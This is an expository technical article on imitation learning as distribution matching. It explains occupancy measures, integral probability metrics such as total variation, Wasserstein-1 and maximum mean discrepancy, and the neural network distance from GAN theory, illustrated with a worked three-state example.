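# Integral probability metrics and neural network distance as objectives for imitation learning

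## Imitation as matching a distribution over states and actions

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from recordings of an expert doing it. The program receives no scores for its attempts, so it must learn to behave like the expert from the recordings and, sometimes, from practice. Engineers have used the method for self-driving cars, robot arms, helicopters and video games, and *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) also lists text generation as an application.

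One approach to imitation learning describes the expert's behaviour as a probability distribution over states and actions, and trains the learner until its own distribution is close to the expert's. Integral probability metrics are a family of ways to measure how close the two distributions are. Each metric uses a class of functions, and the distance is the largest difference that any function in the class shows between its average values under the two distributions. When the functions are neural networks of limited size, researchers call this the neural network distance.

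### States, actions and return

The usual model of the task is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, transition probabilities (the chance of each next state, given the current state and action) and a reward function that assigns a number to each state-action pair. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

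A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The expert follows one policy, and the demonstrations are the resulting sequences of states and actions, without the rewards. Training adjusts a second policy, the learner's. The expert can be a person or another program. It need not be especially good, and Foster and colleagues allow it to be any policy.

The return of a policy is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards counting for less. If rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, then

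return = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ]

where E stands for the average over all the chance involved, in the environment and in the policy's own choices. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ), which goes by the name of effective horizon. With γ = 0.9 it is 10, so although the process runs for ever, the return depends mostly on the first few dozen steps. The return gap is the expert's return minus the learner's.

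A three-state example illustrates these quantities. It is adapted, with simpler numbers, from one that Xu, Li and Yu (2020) built for a proof in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*. Every run starts in state s0, and γ = 0.9. Action a1 leads to state s1 and action a2 leads to state s2, and a run never leaves s1 or s2 after entering it. The reward is 1 for every step in s1 and 0 everywhere else. The expert always takes a1. The learner takes a1 with probability 0.8 and a2 with probability 0.2.

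The expert therefore earns 1 at every step after the first, for a discounted return of 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9. The learner earns the same in 80% of its runs and nothing in the others, so its average return is 7.2 and the return gap is 1.8.

### The occupancy measure

Return is a sum over time, and time is awkward to work with, because two policies that differ at one step are in different places at all the later ones. The occupancy measure removes it. For a policy π, the occupancy of a state s and action a is

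ρ(s,a) = (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(at step t the policy is in s and takes a)

The occupancy of a state-action pair is the share of discounted time that the policy spends on that pair. The factor 1−γ cancels the total discount weight of all the steps, so the occupancies add up to 1 and form a probability distribution. Some papers leave the factor out. In *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008), an occupancy is the expected discounted number of visits, and the occupancies add up to 1/(1−γ).

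In the example, the first step has weight 0.1 and all the later steps together have weight 0.9. The action makes no difference in s1 or s2, so each of those states can count as a single state-action pair.

| State and action | Reward | Expert's occupancy | Learner's occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0, a1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| s0, a2 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| s1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| s2 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |

Return turns out to be an average over this distribution. Write the expected reward at step t as a sum over pairs, then swap the order of the two sums, which is legitimate because the rewards are bounded and γ is below 1:

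return = Σₜ γᵗ Σₛₐ Pr(s and a at step t) · r(s,a)

= Σₛₐ r(s,a) · Σₜ γᵗ Pr(s and a at step t)

= 1/(1−γ) · Σₛₐ ρ(s,a) r(s,a)

So the return equals the effective horizon times the average reward under the occupancy measure. This gives 10 × 0.9 = 9 for the expert and 10 × 0.72 = 7.2 for the learner, as before.

A policy's occupancies for each state must sum to (1−γ) times the probability of starting there, plus γ times the flow from the state-action pairs that lead to it. The learner's 0.72 for s1 is 0.9 × (0.08 + 0.72). Syed and colleagues proved that any set of non-negative numbers obeying this rule is the occupancy measure of some policy, and that dividing each pair's occupancy by the total for its state recovers the policy. In the learner's column, 0.08/(0.08 + 0.02) gives the probability of 0.8. The division fails only in states that the policy never reaches, like s2 for the expert, where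 the choice of action has no effect.

Because of this correspondence, searching over policies is equivalent to searching over occupancy measures, which are often easier to handle. The return is a complicated function of the policy's probabilities but a weighted sum of the occupancies. Syed and colleagues used this to turn their version of the problem into a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

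### Why match distributions when the reward is missing

If the reward function were available, the designer could train the policy on it directly by reinforcement learning (improving a policy by trial and error on its rewards). Usually nobody knows how to write it down. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving. A driver trades off following distance, speed, pedestrians, the curb, the number of lane changes and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a reward function would need an exact weight for each. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but did not believe they could specify those weights with any confidence. They added that engineers in practice tweak the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right. Showing someone how to drive is far easier than specifying a reward function for driving.

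By the return formula, a learner whose occupancy measure equals the expert's has the same return as the expert for any reward r that depends only on states and actions. The learner can therefore match the expert's return without knowing the reward. If the expert is suboptimal, the learner is equally suboptimal.

Abbeel and Ng used a narrower form of the same argument. They assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, such as whether a car has just hit something. It is then enough to match the expert's discounted total for each feature. They noted that their algorithm may never recover the true weights and that its guarantee does not require this.

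Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, dropped the assumption about features and studied inferring a reward function from the demonstrations (inverse reinforcement learning) and then training a policy on it. If the inference can pick any reward function, with no penalty for complexity, the resulting policy has exactly the expert's occupancy measure. The inferred rewards are the Lagrange multipliers that enforce equal occupancy at every state-action pair. On this view, the reward function is a by-product, and one might as well match the occupancy measures directly.

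All this assumes that the learner can match the target distribution, which is not always possible. *RAIL* (2026) considers a student policy that observes less than its teacher. The student assigns the same action probabilities to any two states that look the same to it, so it cannot imitate a teacher that acts differently in them, however long it trains.

### Behavioural cloning

Behavioural cloning, the oldest and simplest method, treats the demonstrations as a labelled dataset, with states as inputs and the expert's actions as labels. It fits a policy by supervised learning, without using occupancy measures. The fit usually maximises the probability that the policy gives to the recorded actions. This is equivalent to minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of mismatch between two distributions, from the expert's action probabilities to the learner's, averaged over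 the states the expert visits. Training needs no access to the environment, which is very convenient for a robot or a car.

An early success was ALVINN, a neural network that drove a converted Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes how it learned to predict a human driver's steering direction from a 30-by-32-pixel image in under five minutes of training. It then drove at up to 20 miles per hour. Pomerleau recognized that because a competent driver stays in the middle of the road, the network never sees how to return there when it eventually drifts. He therefore shifted and rotated each camera image in software to create 14 extra views, as if the van were slightly out of position, and gave each view a corrected steering direction. He could do this because he knew the camera's geometry and had a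 simple model of steering, but most tasks have no similar way to generate corrected examples.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explained the general problem in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Supervised learning assumes that training and test inputs come from the same distribution. A policy's actions determine its future inputs, so this assumption fails as soon as the policy makes a mistake. The policy may then be in a state unlike any in the demonstrations, where it hasn't learned what to do and is more likely to make another mistake. In robotics, the first mistake can be as small as a slightly misaligned grasp, an example from the survey *Physical AI* (2026).

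How much such errors accumulate depends on the setting. Ross and colleagues cite a worst case that is quadratic in the length of the task, while *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes growth that can be exponential in continuous control. Foster and colleagues found that, with a logarithmic training loss, the dependence on task length is milder than theorists had expected. To address the accumulation of errors, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, an algorithm in which the expert labels the states that the learner visits. It helps only if the expert is still available.

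In the three-state example, the expert spends 0.1 of its discounted time in s0 and 0.9 in s1. The learner errs with probability 0.2 in s0 and cannot err in s1, so its action error, averaged over the expert's states, is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. An error of 2% on held-out demonstrations would probably look good, yet the learner loses 1.8 of a possible return of 9, or a fifth, because one wrong choice in s0 loses the reward from every later step. With γ = 0.99, the averaged error falls to 0.002 and the learner still loses a fifth of the return.

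The example doesn't show how one mistake can lead to others, because there are no further decisions to get wrong in s2. With enough data and a flexible policy, cloning would learn that the expert always takes a1. The figure of 0.8 represents imperfect learning from too little data or training.

The learner's deviation from the expert does show up in the occupancy measures. State s2 has occupancy 0 for the expert and 0.18 for the learner, a discrepancy nine times as large as at either state-action pair in s0. But detecting it requires running the learner to see which states it visits.

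### What a distance has to do

Imitating by matching two distributions requires choosing how to measure the difference between them. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this choice as central to the subject. A distance used as a training objective must be computable from samples and give the policy a usable signal, and it should be small only when the learner performs well.

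The expert's occupancy measure can be sampled only from a fixed batch of recordings, and the learner's only by running the learner, because the transition probabilities are unknown in most tasks. A formula that requires the exact probability of each state-action pair therefore cannot be used directly.

The policy improves by reinforcement learning, so the distance has to yield a stand-in reward for each state and action the policy visits. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, regard the quality of these rewards as critical to stable training. A distance that is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 otherwise is well defined, but it gives the same value to a learner that takes a1 with probability 0.8 and to one that takes it with probability 0.99, so it gives the policy no signal for improvement.

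A distance can also be easy to estimate but miss differences that affect the return. For example, if we compare only how much time each policy spends in s0, the value is 0.1 for both, so the distance is zero even though their returns differ by 1.8. The designer does not know the reward, so the distance has to reflect any difference between the policies that could matter under a plausible reward function.

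Ho and Ermon explained why requiring the learner's occupancy to equal the expert's at every state-action pair is impractical, even though it would miss no difference between them. In a large environment, a finite set of demonstrations gives most pairs an estimated occupancy of exactly zero, including many that the expert would have reached if the recording had gone on longer. A learner that matched those estimates exactly would have to avoid every pair with an estimate of zero.

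## What an integral probability metric is and how the function class shapes it

An integral probability metric (IPM) compares two distributions through averages, such as the expert's average speed or average distance from the curb. Even a small batch of recordings can give a fair estimate of these averages, so comparing them avoids the difficulty with exact matching that Ho and Ermon described.

### Definition and basic properties

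Let P and Q be two distributions over state-action pairs, and let F be a class of real-valued functions of a state-action pair, the critics. The IPM for F is

d(P,Q) = sup over f in F of | E_P[f] − E_Q[f] |

where E_P[f] is the average of f under P. "Sup" means the least upper bound, which is simply the maximum when some critic reaches it. The name comes from Müller (1997), in *Integral Probability Metrics and Their Generating Classes of Functions*, and "integral" refers to the averages, which are integrals when the distributions are continuous.

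When P and Q are occupancy measures, every critic is also a possible reward function. By the return formula, the return gap under a reward f is the effective horizon times the difference between the averages of f under P and Q. The IPM is therefore the largest return gap, in either direction, that any reward in F would produce, divided by the effective horizon. In the three-state example, the true reward averages 0.9 for the expert and 0.72 for the learner, so any class that contains this reward gives a distance of at least 0.18.

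An IPM is symmetric in P and Q, is zero when they are equal, and obeys the triangle inequality because the absolute difference in averages for each critic obeys it. But an IPM can also be zero when the distributions differ. For example, comparing only the time spent in s0 is an IPM with a single critic, and it is zero for the expert and the learner even though their distributions differ. An IPM is therefore a pseudometric (Müller writes "semimetric"). It is a metric exactly when, for any two different distributions, some critic in F has different averages under them.

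Müller also worked out which critics one can add to a class without changing any distance. Adding a constant to a critic has no effect because the constant cancels in the difference, and flipping its sign has no effect because of the absolute value. A weighted average of several critics cannot give a larger difference than the best of them. A small class can therefore give the same distance as a much larger one. On the real line, the step functions that jump from 0 to 1 at some threshold generate the Kolmogorov metric, the largest gap between two cumulative distribution functions. Müller proved that this distance stays the same if one adds every function whose rises and falls add up to at most 1.

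Enlarging the class F can raise the distance but never lower it, since the supremum runs over more critics. Doubling every critic doubles the distance, so an IPM value has meaning only relative to its class. If F contains every function, any critic that separates P from Q can be multiplied by an arbitrarily large number, so the distance is infinite whenever P and Q differ. *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2009) states this as a theorem. A distance that is always either zero or infinite is useless for training, so every usable IPM limits its critics somehow.

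The maximising critic, which statisticians call the witness function, carries more information than the distance itself. It tends to be high where P has more probability than Q and low where P has less, as far as the class allows. *Two-sample Statistics Based on Anisotropic Kernels* (2017) cautions that a witness function from a kernel class shows where the two densities deviate but does not estimate the difference between them. In imitation learning, the critic can serve as the missing reward. If P is the expert's distribution, a learner that raises the critic's average over its own behaviour narrows the gap between that average and the expert's.

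### Bounded critics and total variation

If F contains every function with values between 0 and 1, the best critic is 1 wherever the expert's occupancy exceeds the learner's and 0 wherever it is lower, because any other value would reduce the difference between the two expectations. The IPM is then the sum of the expert's excesses. This sum is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event.

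The expert's occupancy minus the learner's is 0.02 at (s0, a1), −0.02 at (s0, a2), 0.18 at s1 and −0.18 at s2. The best critic is 1 at (s0, a1) and s1, and 0 at (s0, a2) and s2. Its mean is 1 under the expert's occupancy and 0.8 under the learner's, so the total variation is 0.20. This is ten times the learner's action error of 0.02, because the occupancy measure also counts the time the learner spends in s2 after its mistake.

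The distance also falls steadily as the learner improves. If the learner takes a2 with probability p, the four differences have sizes 0.1p, 0.1p, 0.9p and 0.9p, so the total variation is p. For example, a learner that takes a1 with probability 0.99 is at distance 0.01.

Papers differ by a factor of two in how they define total variation. Sriperumbudur and colleagues allow critics between −1 and 1, which gives 0.40 here. *On Imitation in Mean-Field Games* (Ramponi, He and colleagues, 2023), which studies imitation in games with a very large population of players, uses the same range to rewrite the summed absolute difference between two occupancy measures as a largest return gap. This range is twice as wide as 0 to 1, so it gives twice the distance. Only the width matters, because any constant added to a critic cancels.

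### Lipschitz critics and Wasserstein-1

Total variation does not depend on how far apart two state-action pairs are. If the expert always stops a robot arm at one point and the learner always stops it a millimetre away, the total variation is 1, the same as if the learner had stopped it across the room. We can avoid this by choosing a distance D(x,y) between state-action pairs and restricting F to the 1-Lipschitz functions, whose values at x and y differ by at most D(x,y). A critic's values at two points a millimetre apart can then differ by no more than the small distance between them.

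The Kantorovich-Rubinstein theorem states that the IPM over 1-Lipschitz critics equals the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is defined in terms of moving probability mass. If the learner's distribution is a pile of sand that must be reshaped into the expert's, a transport plan specifies how much sand goes from each point to each other point. Each plan has a total, the sum of the amounts moved times the distances they travel, and the Wasserstein-1 distance is the smallest total any plan can achieve.

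Half of the theorem takes one line. A transport plan is a way of drawing a pair of points (X,Y) together, with X distributed like the expert and Y like the learner. For any 1-Lipschitz f,

E[f(X)] − E[f(Y)] = E[f(X) − f(Y)] ≤ E[D(X,Y)]

so no critic can score more than any plan costs. The harder half is that the best critic and the cheapest plan meet at the same number.

In the example, let d be the distance between s1 and s2, let e be the distance between the two actions in s0, and put every pair in s0 at distance 1 from s1 and from s2. For d and e up to 1, the cheapest plan moves 0.18 from s2 to s1 and 0.02 from (s0, a2) to (s0, a1), at a cost of

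W₁ = 0.18d + 0.02e

With d = e = 1 this is 0.20. All distinct pairs are then at distance 1, so the 1-Lipschitz functions are those with a range of at most 1, and Wasserstein-1 coincides with total variation. With d = 0.1 and e = 1 it is 0.018 + 0.02 = 0.038. A critic shows that no plan has a smaller total. The critic with value 1 at (s0, a1), 0 at (s0, a2), 0.1 at s1 and 0 at s2 is 1-Lipschitz and scores 0.02 × 1 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.038. This equals the plan's total, so both the plan and the critic are optimal.

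Setting d to 0.1 would be a poor choice for this task, though it might seem reasonable if s1 and s2 were two nearly identical camera images. The two states differ by a full unit of reward, and all the lost return comes from time spent in s2, yet more than half of the 0.038 now comes from the choice of action in s0. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* calls the distance D a modelling choice and suggests kinematic distance for a robot that handles objects, geodesic distance (the length of the shortest available path) for navigation, and distance between learned features when the observations are high-dimensional.

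### Kernel critics and maximum mean discrepancy

Computing total variation or Wasserstein-1 involves searching for a critic or a plan. For one family of function classes, the best critic can be found algebraically. These classes are defined using a kernel k(x,y), which is a similarity score between two points. The kernel defines a space of functions built as weighted sums of the functions k(x,·), with a norm ‖f‖ that measures the size of a function and an inner product ⟨f,g⟩ like that of ordinary vectors. In this space, f(x) equals the inner product of f with k(x,·), which is called the reproducing property. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the IPM whose critics are all the functions in this space with norm at most 1.

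Write μ_P for the average of k(X,·) when X is drawn from P, which is itself a function in the space and goes by the name of mean embedding. The reproducing property gives E_P[f] = ⟨f, μ_P⟩, and therefore

E_P[f] − E_Q[f] = ⟨f, μ_P − μ_Q⟩ ≤ ‖f‖ · ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖

The inequality is Cauchy-Schwarz. It becomes an equality when f points in the same direction as μ_P − μ_Q, so the best critic is μ_P − μ_Q divided by its own norm, and the MMD is ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖. Squaring and expanding gives

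MMD² = E[k(X,X′)] + E[k(Y,Y′)] − 2E[k(X,Y)]

where X and X′ are independent draws from P, and Y and Y′ from Q. All three terms are average similarities, which one can estimate from samples without training anything. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test for Functional Data* (2020) describes this removal of the supremum as the crucial observation behind the use of MMD. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) built statistical tests on it for deciding whether two samples come from the same distribution, even when the samples are graphs.

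The simplest kernel is the identity kernel, which is 1 when x = y and 0 otherwise. The average similarity of two draws is then the probability that they coincide. For two draws from the expert it is 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82, for two from the learner 0.5576, and for one from each 0.1 × 0.08 + 0.9 × 0.72 = 0.656. So

MMD² = 0.82 + 0.5576 − 2 × 0.656 = 0.0656

and the MMD is about 0.256. The best critic is the vector of occupancy differences divided by 0.256, or about 0.08, −0.08, 0.70 and −0.70.

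The kernel shapes the MMD as the distance D shapes Wasserstein-1. If the kernel gives s1 and s2 a similarity of 0.9 instead of 0, the MMD falls to about 0.085. If it gives them a similarity of 1, every function in the space takes the same value at both states, and the MMD is 0.028, all of it from the actions in s0. With such a kernel, the MMD is only a pseudometric. A kernel is characteristic when different distributions always have different mean embeddings, and the MMD is then a true metric. The identity kernel on a finite set is characteristic because the mean embedding is the table of probabilities.

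### Linear critics in early apprenticeship learning

The critics can also be weighted sums w·φ of fixed features φ₁, …, φₖ of a state-action pair, with a limit on the size of the weights. If the sum of the squared weights is at most 1 (an ℓ2 ball), the Cauchy-Schwarz argument applies again, and the IPM is the Euclidean distance between the two distributions' average feature vectors. This is also the MMD for the kernel φ(x)·φ(y).

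In 2004, Abbeel and Ng minimised the IPM over linear functions of the features with weights in the ℓ2 ball, an approach they called matching feature expectations. Their algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. In each round, it searches the ℓ2 ball for the weights under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin, then trains a new policy on the reward with those weights. It stops when the margin falls below a tolerance. In the first round, the margin is the IPM between the expert and the first policy, multiplied by the effective horizon because the feature totals are not normalised. In later rounds, it is the same scaled distance from the expert to the nearest mixture of the policies found so far, where a mixture picks one policy at random at the start of each run and follows it throughout.

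Abbeel and Ng's theory assumes true weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. The ℓ2 ball they search includes all of these weights, so a small margin in the search implies a small return gap under the true reward. A distance built on a fixed list of features ignores any difference between policies that the features don't capture. In one experiment, Abbeel and Ng divided a 128-by-128 grid into 64 blocks, with one feature per block. Two policies that spend the same discounted time in every block are at distance zero, whatever routes they take inside the blocks. Ignoring those routes did no harm in this experiment because the reward was constant within each block. When the true reward is not exactly a weighted sum of the features, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest error in the fit.

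Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, objected that matching the expert's features prevents the learner from doing much better than the expert, as well as much worse. They required the weights to be non-negative and sum to 1, which requires knowing in advance that more of each feature is better, and trained the policy to maximise its advantage over the expert under the worst such weights. The worst case always puts all the weight on a single feature. Their objective has no absolute value and the class does not contain the negatives of its critics, so it is not strictly an IPM, and it lets the learner surpass the expert.

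Suppose the roles in the example are swapped, so that the expert takes a1 only 80% of the time and the learner always takes it, and the only feature is time spent in s1. An IPM gives a distance of 0.18, and minimizing it would push the learner towards the expert's mistakes. The one-sided objective is −0.18, an advantage for the learner. Syed and Schapire also noted that adding a negated copy of each feature, plus a feature that is always zero, recovers the class of rewards that Abbeel and Ng assumed. With those additions the objective is a proper IPM, equal to the largest gap on any single feature (the ℓ∞ norm of the difference).

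### What the values have in common

When each of the four state-action pairs has its own indicator feature, the example shows how these classes nest. In *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) also sort the methods by the norm each applies to the difference between occupancy measures.

| Limit on the critics | Distance | Value |
|---|---|---|
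| Absolute weights sum to at most 1 | Largest gap on one feature | 0.18 |
| Squared weights sum to at most 1 | MMD with the identity kernel | 0.256 |
| Every value between −1 and 1 | Total variation, doubled | 0.40 |
| Every value between 0 and 1 | Total variation | 0.20 |
| 1-Lipschitz, d = e = 1 | Wasserstein-1 | 0.20 |
| 1-Lipschitz, d = 0.1, e = 1 | Wasserstein-1 | 0.038 |

In the first three rows, each class contains the one above it, and the distance rises each time. Raising d from 0.1 to 1 also enlarges the Wasserstein-1 class and increases that distance from 0.038 to 0.20. The MMD of 0.256 exceeds the total variation of 0.20 only because its best critic ranges from −0.70 to 0.70, which is wider than the 0 to 1 range of the total variation critics. The two policies are the same in every row, so a learner with an MMD of 0.1 is not necessarily closer to the expert than one with a total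 variation of 0.2.

Choosing a function class therefore means assuming which rewards are plausible. Total variation allows any reward within a fixed range, however abruptly it changes. Wasserstein-1 allows only rewards that change gradually under the chosen distance, and linear critics allow only weighted sums of the listed features. Ho and Ermon traced the failures of early apprenticeship learning to the restriction to linear critics. If no reward in the class explains the expert's behaviour, a learner can match the expert on every critic and still act differently. However, the best critic in a linear class has a simple formula, and earlier work by Ho and others had used such classes to train large neural network policies in environments with hundreds of observation dimensions, though the critics' features still had to be chosen by hand.

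## The neural network distance

Linear critics are limited by the features chosen for them. Neural networks learn their own features during training, so they were the natural next choice of critic. Theorists first studied the resulting distance for generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce images and other data. In a GAN, a generator network turns random noise into samples, and a discriminator network learns to tell those samples from real ones. Training continues until the discriminator can do little better than guess.

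In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) asked how close the generator's distribution must be to the real one when training appears to succeed. Earlier researchers had concluded that the generator minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence if the discriminator can be any function, or the Wasserstein distance if it can be any 1-Lipschitz function. In practice, a discriminator has a fixed number of parameters, so Arora and colleagues defined the neural network distance, which is what training with such a discriminator minimises.

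### Definition

Let F be a class of functions D with values between 0 and 1, such that 1 − D belongs to F whenever D does. Let φ be a concave function on that range, which Arora and colleagues call the measuring function. The distance between distributions P and Q is

d(P,Q) = sup over D in F of { E_P[φ(D)] + E_Q[φ(1−D)] } − 2φ(1/2)

A discriminator scores well if its output is high where P has its mass and low where Q does. The last term subtracts the score of a discriminator that always outputs 1/2. When P and Q are equal, φ(D) + φ(1−D) ≤ 2φ(1/2) at every point because φ is concave, so no discriminator scores higher than the constant one and the distance is zero.

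With φ(t) = t, the expression in braces is E_P[D] + 1 − E_Q[D], and subtracting 2φ(1/2) = 1 leaves

E_P[D] − E_Q[D]

Replacing D by 1 − D flips the sign of this difference. Since both functions are in F, the supremum is the largest absolute difference, so the distance is an IPM. When F is a set of neural networks with a limited number of parameters, this IPM is called the neural network distance.

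With φ(t) = log t, the expression in braces is E_P[log D] + E_Q[log(1−D)], the original GAN objective. If F contains every function with values between 0 and 1, the best discriminator is P(x)/(P(x)+Q(x)), and the distance is twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence. In the three-state example, this discriminator equals 0.56 at (s0, a1) and at s1, and 0 at the two pairs the expert never visits. The distance is 0.150, whereas φ(t) = t with the same class gives the total variation, 0.20. Because log t goes to minus infinity as t approaches zero, practitioners often replace it with log(δ + (1−δ)t) for a small δ.

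Wasserstein GANs use φ(t) = t with a neural network as the critic. Despite the name, they minimise a neural network distance, because no network of limited size can represent every 1-Lipschitz function. Outside GANs, *Theoretical Analysis of Measure Consistency Regularization for Partially Observed Data* (2026) uses the distance as a practical substitute for IPMs with larger function classes.

### Conventions for state-action pairs

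For imitation, P and Q are the occupancy measures of the expert and the learner. Xu and colleagues, in the 2020 paper behind the three-state example, define the distance as

d(ρ_E, ρ_L) = sup over D in F of { E_ρE[D(s,a)] − E_ρL[D(s,a)] }

where ρ_E and ρ_L are the two occupancy measures. There is no absolute value and the critics can take values outside the range 0 to 1. Xu and colleagues ask only that F contain the zero function, which keeps the distance from going negative.

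Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, call the same quantity the R-distance, where R is a class of reward functions. They require R to be symmetric, meaning that −r belongs to R whenever r does. They also use long-run average rewards instead of discounting. In the example, s0 then has no effect on the averages, because each run visits it only once, and the average rewards are 1 for the expert and 0.8 for the learner. The example violates their assumption that a policy keeps returning to every state-action pair it can visit, since no run leaves s1 or s2.

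Arora's and Chen's conventions are equivalent. Subtracting 1/2 from every critic in Arora's class makes the class symmetric, because 1 − D becomes −(D − 1/2), and leaves the distance unchanged, because the constant cancels.

Requiring only that F contain the zero function is a weaker condition, under which the distance can depend on the order of its arguments. Suppose F contains just the zero function and the critic that equals 1 in s1 and 0 elsewhere. The distance from expert to learner is 0.18, but the distance from learner to expert is 0, because the learner spends less time in s1. The distance from expert to learner would also be 0 if the learner scored at least as high as the expert on every critic, as with Syed and Schapire's one-sided objective.

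Whether a network class is symmetric depends on its output layer. If the output is linear, flipping the signs of the last layer's weights gives −f without changing the size of the weights. If the output is a sigmoid (the S-shaped function 1/(1+e^(−z))), the same flip gives 1 − D instead of −D. Xu and colleagues' example of a network class ends in a ReLU, the function max(z, 0), so its critics are never negative. The class contains the zero function but not the negatives of its other members.

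### Why the weights need a bound

An IPM is infinite for any two distributions its critics can distinguish if those critics can be scaled up without limit. A network with a linear output can be scaled up by multiplying the weights of its last layer. In a ReLU network without bias terms (constants added inside each neuron), doubling any one layer's weights doubles the output, so bounding the weights of only one layer does not bound the output. Doubling the weights of all L layers multiplies the output by 2^L.

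A sigmoid output keeps the distance at or below 1 whatever the weights, but large weights allow very steep critics. For example, the critic could be a single sigmoid neuron with weights between −B and B and one input for each of the four state-action pairs, equal to 1 for the current pair and 0 for the others. The distance is then 0.092 with B = 1 and 0.197 with B = 5, and it approaches the total variation of 0.20 as B grows. Arora and colleagues confine the parameters to a ball of radius 1 and limit how fast the output can change with them, as their theorem on sample size requires.

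Chen and colleagues bound the spectral norm of each weight matrix, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, by 1. A ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers, so the network is 1-Lipschitz and the neural network distance cannot exceed the Wasserstein-1 distance between the input vectors' distributions. If the spectral norm of each of L layers is instead at most b, as in Xu and colleagues' class, the bound is b^L times the Wasserstein-1 distance. Practitioners also clip individual weights or add a gradient penalty, which discourages steep critics but does not rule them out.

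### Differences that a limited class misses

A network whose only input is a flag for whether the state is s0 does no better than the single critic that measures time spent in s0. With any number of layers, it gives a distance of 0 between the expert and the learner, even though their returns differ by 1.8. Xu and colleagues give a more extreme case, a class of constant functions, for which every distance is zero.

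Networks with access to every input can also miss large differences. Let μ̂ be the distribution that puts probability 1/m on each of m independent samples from a distribution μ. Arora and colleagues' Corollary 3.2 states that if the critics have p parameters and m is at least p/ε², up to constants and logarithmic factors, then the neural network distance between μ and μ̂ is at most ε with probability at least 1 − e^(−p). This is because any single critic's average over that many samples is very likely to be within ε of its average under μ, and a class with p parameters has so few essentially different critics that an exception among them is unlikely.

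With 10,000 parameters and ε = 0.1, p/ε² is a million. If the true distribution μ has far more than a million separate peaks, μ̂ misses most of them, yet the critics still cannot distinguish the two distributions. Giving the discriminator more samples from μ does not help, because the number of parameters sets the limit. GAN researchers call the practical symptom mode collapse, where a generator produces convincing samples with too little variety.

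In imitation learning, μ̂ may not be the occupancy measure of any policy. For example, a car cannot jump between a million isolated moments from different journeys. So the corollary does not prove that a learner can exploit the critics in this way, but it means that the size of the critic alone cannot rule out a learner that reproduces only a small part of the expert's behaviour.

*Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives strong evidence that a critic somewhat larger than the generator does not solve this problem. The result assumes that local pseudorandom generators exist, which cryptographers widely accept. These functions stretch a short random string into a longer one that no efficient test can tell from random, and each output bit depends on only a few input bits. Under this assumption, some generator networks of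 constant depth stay a constant Wasserstein distance from their target, but no critic of polynomial size, depth and Lipschitz constant can reliably detect the difference. The largest difference any such critic shows shrinks faster than any power of 1/d, where d is the dimension of the data. Chen, Li and colleagues also built a generator network from a candidate local pseudorandom generator, and a discriminator trained in the usual way could not distinguish its output from uniform noise.

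The number of layers in the network also affects how well the distance separates two distributions. *Depth and Feature Learning are Provably Beneficial for Neural Network Discriminators* (Domingo-Enrich, 2021) compares two distributions made of blurred clusters on a grid in d dimensions, with each coordinate of a cluster's center at ±1/2 or ±3/2. One distribution has the clusters whose center coordinates multiply to a positive number, and the other has the rest. Some three-layer ReLU network has a mean output that differs between the two distributions by order 1/d². For two-layer networks with bounded weights, the difference is at most of order d² × 0.77^d. At d = 100, these expressions are 10⁻⁴ and about 4 × 10⁻⁸, leaving out constants. Detecting a difference of 4 × 10⁻⁸ above the sampling noise would take roughly hundreds of trillions of samples.

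*Separation Results between Fixed-Kernel and Feature-Learning Probability Metrics* (Domingo-Enrich and Mroueh, 2021) compares two distances built from the same neurons. The MMD with the corresponding kernel takes the root mean square, over all the neurons, of the difference between a neuron's averages under P and Q. The neural network distance takes the largest difference, which amounts to learning the feature. If P and Q differ only in a rapidly oscillating pattern, few neurons respond to it, so averaging over all of them gives a small MMD. In the paper's construction, the neural network distance exceeds the MMD by a factor that can grow exponentially with the dimension.

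### When zero distance means equal distributions

Corollary 3.2 shows that the distance can be small for very different distributions. *On the Discrimination-Generalization Trade-off in GANs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) gives a condition under which the distance is zero only when the distributions are equal. The condition is that the linear span of F, the set of all weighted sums of critics plus a constant, is dense in the bounded continuous functions. This means that some function in the span comes as close as desired to any bounded continuous function at every point.

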